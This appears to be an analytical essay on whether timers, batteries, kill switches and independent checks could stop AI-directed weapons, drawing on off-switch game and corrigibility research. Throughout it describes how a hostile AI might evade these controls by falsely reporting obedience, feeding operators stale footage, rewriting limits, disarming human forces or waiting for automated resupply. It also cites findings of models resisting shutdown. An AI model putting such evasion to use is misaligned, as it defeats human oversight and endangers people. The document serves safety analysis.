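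Such an exemption would be harder to police than the one for cluster munitions. An inspector can count the submunitions in a shell and weigh one, but a drone that attacks only vehicles may look identical to one that also attacks people. A software update could also make the first drone attack people after the inspection.

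## Whether these mechanisms can stop a weapon directed by AI

If a software update can change what a drone attacks, it may also be able to change what stops the drone. How much this matters depends on what the AI in charge is doing:

- **The AI errs.** Its software is working towards its operators' aims, but it mislabels a vehicle or miscalculates its position.
- **A hostile AI commands weapons.** It wants them to keep working and will interfere with anything that would stop them.
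- **A hostile AI disarms people.** It uses stop commands, or other stop mechanisms, to shut down human forces' weapons when they need them.

A "hostile" AI here is one that pursues an aim its owners would reject and resists correction. It could gain command of weapons by hacking into them, or a military that trusted it could put it in charge. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, which is about small groups of people using AI to seize power, warns that AI systems with strong hacking abilities could take over autonomous weapons a state has already deployed. An AI acting for itself could do the same. Schlatter et al. (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, found that some leading AI models interfered with a shutdown mechanism despite an explicit instruction not to.

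Each trigger relies on a different assumption about the AI:

| Trigger | What it assumes about the AI | The AI errs | A hostile AI commands weapons | A hostile AI disarms people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clock | It cannot reset or disconnect the clock | Shortens the time in which it can err | Works if the clock is separate | It can shorten timers it has access to, or cut off resupply |
| An exhausted component | It cannot get the component replaced or recharged | The same, but less precisely | Works until someone fits a new battery | It may be able to run batteries down early |
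| An onboard limit | It reads the limit correctly and obeys it | Catches a late attack, but not a mislabelled target | Fails if it can rewrite the limit | It can set limits that rule out every attack |
| A human command | It passes on the command and reports honestly | Works if someone notices in time | Fails if it controls the radio or the video | It needs the keys, or a person who has them |
| Detected tampering | It is not part of the approved software | Does nothing | May block a break-in, but not an AI the owner installed | It may be able to fake an intrusion |

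### What a hostile AI can reach

When the AI merely makes a mistake, a person with a working stop command can sometimes correct it. The Conversation's *We need to keep humans in the loop when robots fight wars* contrasts a mine, which nobody can call off, with Phalanx, an American gun that defends ships against missiles. Phalanx can select a target by itself and show its operator an abort button, but it fires unless the operator presses it. The operator may have only seconds to react, but a timer or a draining battery shuts a weapon down on schedule, whether or not the weapon has made a mistake.

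If a hostile AI is in command, self-deactivation becomes more reliable than remote termination. The AI can ignore a stop command and report that it obeyed, or show the operator old footage of an empty road so that nobody sends the command. But it cannot stop a battery from running down, and it cannot extend a timer that a soldier set by hand before launch if the timer has no data connection to the guidance computer.

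A timer that can be changed by radio gives much less protection than a fixed one. If a hostile AI could send the signal that restarts the timer on mines from the MOPMS dispenser, it would be held to the limit of three restarts only as long as it could not alter the counter.

Tamper protection can help the AI. The software check will pass an AI that the military installed, and engineers who later open the drone to remove it will set off the tamper sensor.

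Remote commands are the mechanism most useful to an AI trying to disarm people. After the armed group ISIS captured three Iraqi army divisions' worth of American-supplied equipment, Scientific American's *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry* argued for considering a way to disable weapons remotely. Such a switch might have stopped ISIS from using the captured tanks, but an AI with the codes could also have stopped the Iraqi army from using them.

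One way to reduce this danger is to fit remote stops only where nobody is present to stop the weapon. A tank crew can stop its own tank, so a remote stop mainly helps if somebody steals it. The remote stop also gives a hostile AI a way to disable the tank while the crew is using it. An autonomous drone has nobody on board, so the case for a remote stop is much stronger.

Clocks and batteries are harder to misuse, as long as they accept no messages. For example, a false signal cannot drain a reserve battery in a depot if only the physical shock of launch can start it.

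### Why independence matters

A stop mechanism is independent of the AI if nothing the AI concludes, reports or changes can prevent the stop. A mine's battery meets this test, but the check that let the munition attack the milk tanker did not, because the targeting software was checking its own output.

A second check that is independent of the targeting software can greatly reduce mistaken attacks, even when the AI is not hostile. Suppose the software mislabels one civilian vehicle in 1,000 as a target, and the second check catches 99% of those mistakes. The munition would then attack one civilian vehicle in 100,000. But if the second check runs the same model on the same image, it catches none of the mistakes, and the rate stays at one in 1,000. Using two models trained on similar photographs would probably give a rate somewhere in between, since both would mislabel many of the same vehicles.

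Time and place are easier to check independently than the identity of a target. A small processor with its own clock and satellite receiver could disconnect the warhead whenever the munition was outside its permitted area or past its deadline. It would not depend on the AI's judgement, although a false satellite signal could still cause it to fail. Identifying the target is the most important judgement in an attack and the hardest to check independently, because no device that simple can recognize a milk tanker.

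The check can also lose its independence during the weapon's life. If engineers later connect the small processor to the guidance computer so they can update both at once, an AI that controls the updates can switch off the check.

### How many live weapons expiry allows

A timer limits how many weapons can be live at once, as well as how long each one lasts. If a force releases munitions at a steady rate, the number of live ones grows until as many expire each day as the force releases. From then on:

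live munitions = number released per day × lifetime in days

A force that releases 500 munitions a day with a 15-day timer will have 7,500 live at once. With a four-hour timer, which is one-sixth of a day, it will have about 83. The American mine settings give these results:

| Timer | Live munitions at 500 a day | Time until all have expired if releases stop |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 7,500 | 15 days |
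| 48 hours | 1,000 | 48 hours |
| 4 hours | About 83 | 4 hours |

These figures assume that every timer works and that no munition explodes early. If one timer in 1,000 never expired, the force would add a permanently live munition every two days. After a year there would be about 180 of them, more than twice the 83 munitions that would be live at once if every four-hour timer worked. As a backup, a battery that eventually ran out in every munition would prevent this build-up.

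The limit holds against a hostile AI only if people control the timer settings and the supply of munitions. If the AI could change the timers from four hours to 15 days, it would raise the number of live munitions from 83 to 7,500 without launching any more per day. If it kept the four-hour timer but could get 5,000 munitions a day, it would have about 833 live at once.

The AI could also launch its munitions all at once instead of at the steady rate. If it controlled a depot with 50,000 munitions and enough launchers, all 50,000 could be live for the next four hours. Expiry would stop the AI from keeping that force in the field but would not prevent the first attack.

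The formula also counts only the munitions that are live at any moment, so with 83 live the force could still carry out up to 500 attacks a day. For reusable drones, each return to service after a battery change counts as a new release, so people would have to control the charging stations and workshops as well as the factories.

A human army with short-lived weapons depends on resupply too. If a hostile AI stopped deliveries, the army could keep using its stocks, because the timers on stored munitions have not started. Once the stocks ran out, a minefield with 15-day timers would disappear within 15 days.

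### The off-switch game

Instead of putting the stop out of the AI's reach, designers could try to give the AI a reason to accept it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied when a machine would have such a reason. Their game has a human and a robot that wants whatever is best for the human but is unsure what that is. The robot is considering an action worth *U* to the human, where *U* may be negative. It has three options:

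- Act at once and bypass the human. The expected value is E[*U*].
- Switch itself off. The value is 0.
- Propose the action and wait. A rational human allows it if *U* is at least 0 and otherwise switches the robot off, so the expected value is E[max(*U*, 0)].

Waiting is never worse than the other options, because max(*U*, 0) is at least as large as both *U* and 0. If the robot is uncertain whether the action would turn out good or bad, waiting is strictly better. The human's decision gives the robot information it lacks, so the robot has a reason to leave its off switch working.

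*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with an example from Stuart Russell, who helped devise the game. A robot assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its user. It estimates that the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, there is a 60% chance that she agrees, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18 on average.

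The advantage of asking shrinks as the assistant becomes more confident. If it believes the value is between −10 and 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. A robot that is completely certain gains nothing by asking, and it will leave the switch alone only if it expects the human to make no mistakes.

The result depends on strong assumptions. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lists three premises: the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out unsure what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. The robot must also lose nothing by asking.

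Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. They also accept that a robot should sometimes overrule the human, such as when the human is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a driverless car. A more uncertain robot has more reason to defer, but too much uncertainty makes it less useful.

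### Why the result does not carry over directly to weapons

The software in a loitering munition is designed to recognize vehicles and steer towards them. When it labels a vehicle a missile launcher with 93% confidence, the other 7% is uncertainty about what the vehicle is, not about whether the commander wants launchers destroyed. The software is not designed to work out what its commander wants, so it lacks the uncertainty that gives the machine in the game a reason to let somebody stop it.

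The game also has only one human, whose decisions the robot can trust as evidence of what that person wants. In a war, the enemy would also want to switch the weapon off, and a forged stop command is not evidence of what the weapon's owner wants.

Asking is rarely free in a war either. Suppose the hotel assistant has to ask over an unreliable link and treats a missing answer as a refusal. With the delivery rates used earlier for a clear link and a jammed one, the average values are:

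| Option | Unsure assistant (−40 to 60) | Confident assistant (−10 to 90) |
|---|---|---|
| Book at once | 10 | 40 |
| Ask, and every answer arrives | 18 | 40.5 |
| Ask, and 80% of answers arrive | 14.4 | 32.4 |
| Ask, and 30% of answers arrive | 5.4 | 12.2 |

The unsure assistant should still ask over the clear link, but not over the jammed one. The confident assistant should ask only if about 99% of answers arrive. A weapon that reasoned like this would have an incentive to bypass its operator whenever an enemy jammed the link, even if its goals matched the operator's exactly. Neth makes a similar point about garbled answers, where the robot may mistake a "no" for a "yes".

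The weapon and its operator also have different information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that a helpful AI may then do better by avoiding shutdown, even if the human is perfectly rational. In one example, a user wants to delete files. Only she knows whether her operating system is old or new, and only the assistant knows which system its code was written for. If the assistant always asks before running the code, the average payoff is 1. The average rises to 1.75 if it asks only about new code and runs old code without asking, because old code does little harm on a new system.

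A munition close to its target is in a similar position. Its camera may show things the operator cannot see, while the operator may know about a ceasefire that the munition does not. Giving the operator better video would not necessarily solve this, because Garber and colleagues found cases in which an AI deferred less when the human had more information.

More fundamentally, the game assumes that the robot has the right goal, but people need an off switch most when the goal is wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which 10% of robots have a sign error in their goals, so they count a certain harm as a benefit. In half of those cases, or 5% of the total, the robot does something that reduces the human's reward by 50. This lowers the average reward by 2.5, which is more than the 2 that a human can gain at most in any round. Adding a shutdown option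 does not help, because the faulty robot ignores the instruction.

Carey then hard-codes the robot to obey a shutdown instruction whatever its goals, and the average payoff becomes 0.9. But the loss returns if the robot can avoid situations where the button works. A drone might do this by flying behind a hill, out of reach of the operator's radio signal, though a timer inside the drone would still run out there.

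Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small, simple module that has code engineers can verify and that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. The AI should also have no incentive to damage or ignore the module. For a munition, the module might be a timer and a switch in the warhead's firing circuit. Engineers could probably build that today, but nobody has shown how to give a weapon the right kind of uncertainty about its commander's wishes.

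Other work suggests that the incentive problem is hard in general. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves theorems suggesting that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) argues that no single reward function can meet a standard set of shutdown criteria in every situation, and proposes separate safety objectives that always take priority over the task. Such objectives might prevent the failure imagined in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), where a unit with orders to "defend at all costs" ignores a recall because it conflicts with its mission.

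The off-switch game is probably more relevant to an AI that plans operations than to one that steers a munition. A planning system can send an officer a proposal and wait an hour for an answer, and it could have good reason to be unsure what the officer wants.

### Would stop mechanisms hinder a takeover?

Optimists can start from four requirements for an AI to wipe out humanity, which a researcher at the think tank RAND describes in Scientific American. The AI would have to adopt that objective, gain control of key physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and keep operating without human support.

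Stop mechanisms make it harder for an AI to keep control of physical systems and to manage without people. If every captured munition expires within four hours, the AI needs someone to load and launch replacements. If each launcher needs a code entered by hand, the AI also needs someone who knows the code. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) warns about AI cyberattacks but accepts that physical controls and human overrides can limit the harm even from platforms that carry strategic weapons.

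The best reply is that the AI can choose when to act. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that an AI that had gained control would be in no hurry and could order some people to act against others. An AI that knew about the timers could also cooperate until its owners had automated the factories, depots and launchers, after which expiry would hardly limit it.

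A takeover might also be complete before the timers ran out. Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough for a successful coup when they could keep other forces from intervening. If an AI needed its weapons for only two days, a 15-day timer would make no difference. A four-hour timer would force it to resupply them many times, unless it won with the first salvo.

Sceptics doubt that the safeguards would hinder a takeover at all. An AI capable of defeating a state could probably steal the state's keys, alter its software updates or win the trust of the officers in charge. Remote termination would then make the takeover easier, because the AI could use it to disarm human forces without firing at them.

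People may also give up control long before then. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that militaries will replace human operators with faster AI systems until operations become too complex for people to oversee. In a scenario from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), states hand fleets of tens of millions of drones to AI systems and program them to attack if a rival crosses a red line. Leaders who want to reverse this find it difficult in practice, and doing so makes them look weak to their own public, so a working stop command could still go unused.

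The best reply to the sceptics is that a capable AI still has to overcome each obstacle, and hacking does not work on all of them. Suppose it has an 80% chance of getting past each of four safeguards. Its chance of getting past all four is about 41% if the safeguards are independent, but still 80% if one stolen password opens them all. Each additional step also gives people another opportunity to notice the attempt. However, these figures apply only if the AI has to try, and its chances improve if it can wait for a better moment.

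Experiments have not settled how likely a hostile AI is. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies and judges loss of control "weakly plausible". That label describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of losing control. None of the studies gave strong grounds for predicting how AI systems behave in real use, and they covered only systems from mid-2025 or earlier.

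Stop mechanisms seem most likely to help against an AI that acts too early, while it still depends on people to load, charge and repair its weapons. They would help much less if people had already made the AI self-sufficient. Military decisions about whether to automate resupply therefore affect how much protection expiry offers.

Rival states may share an interest in that decision. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that each might do best to insist that its adversaries keep people in control of their weapons, since a fully autonomous enemy force could be more dangerous than one under human command. An inspector would struggle to tell from a drone's software who commands it, but could more easily see whether people or machines load the launchers.
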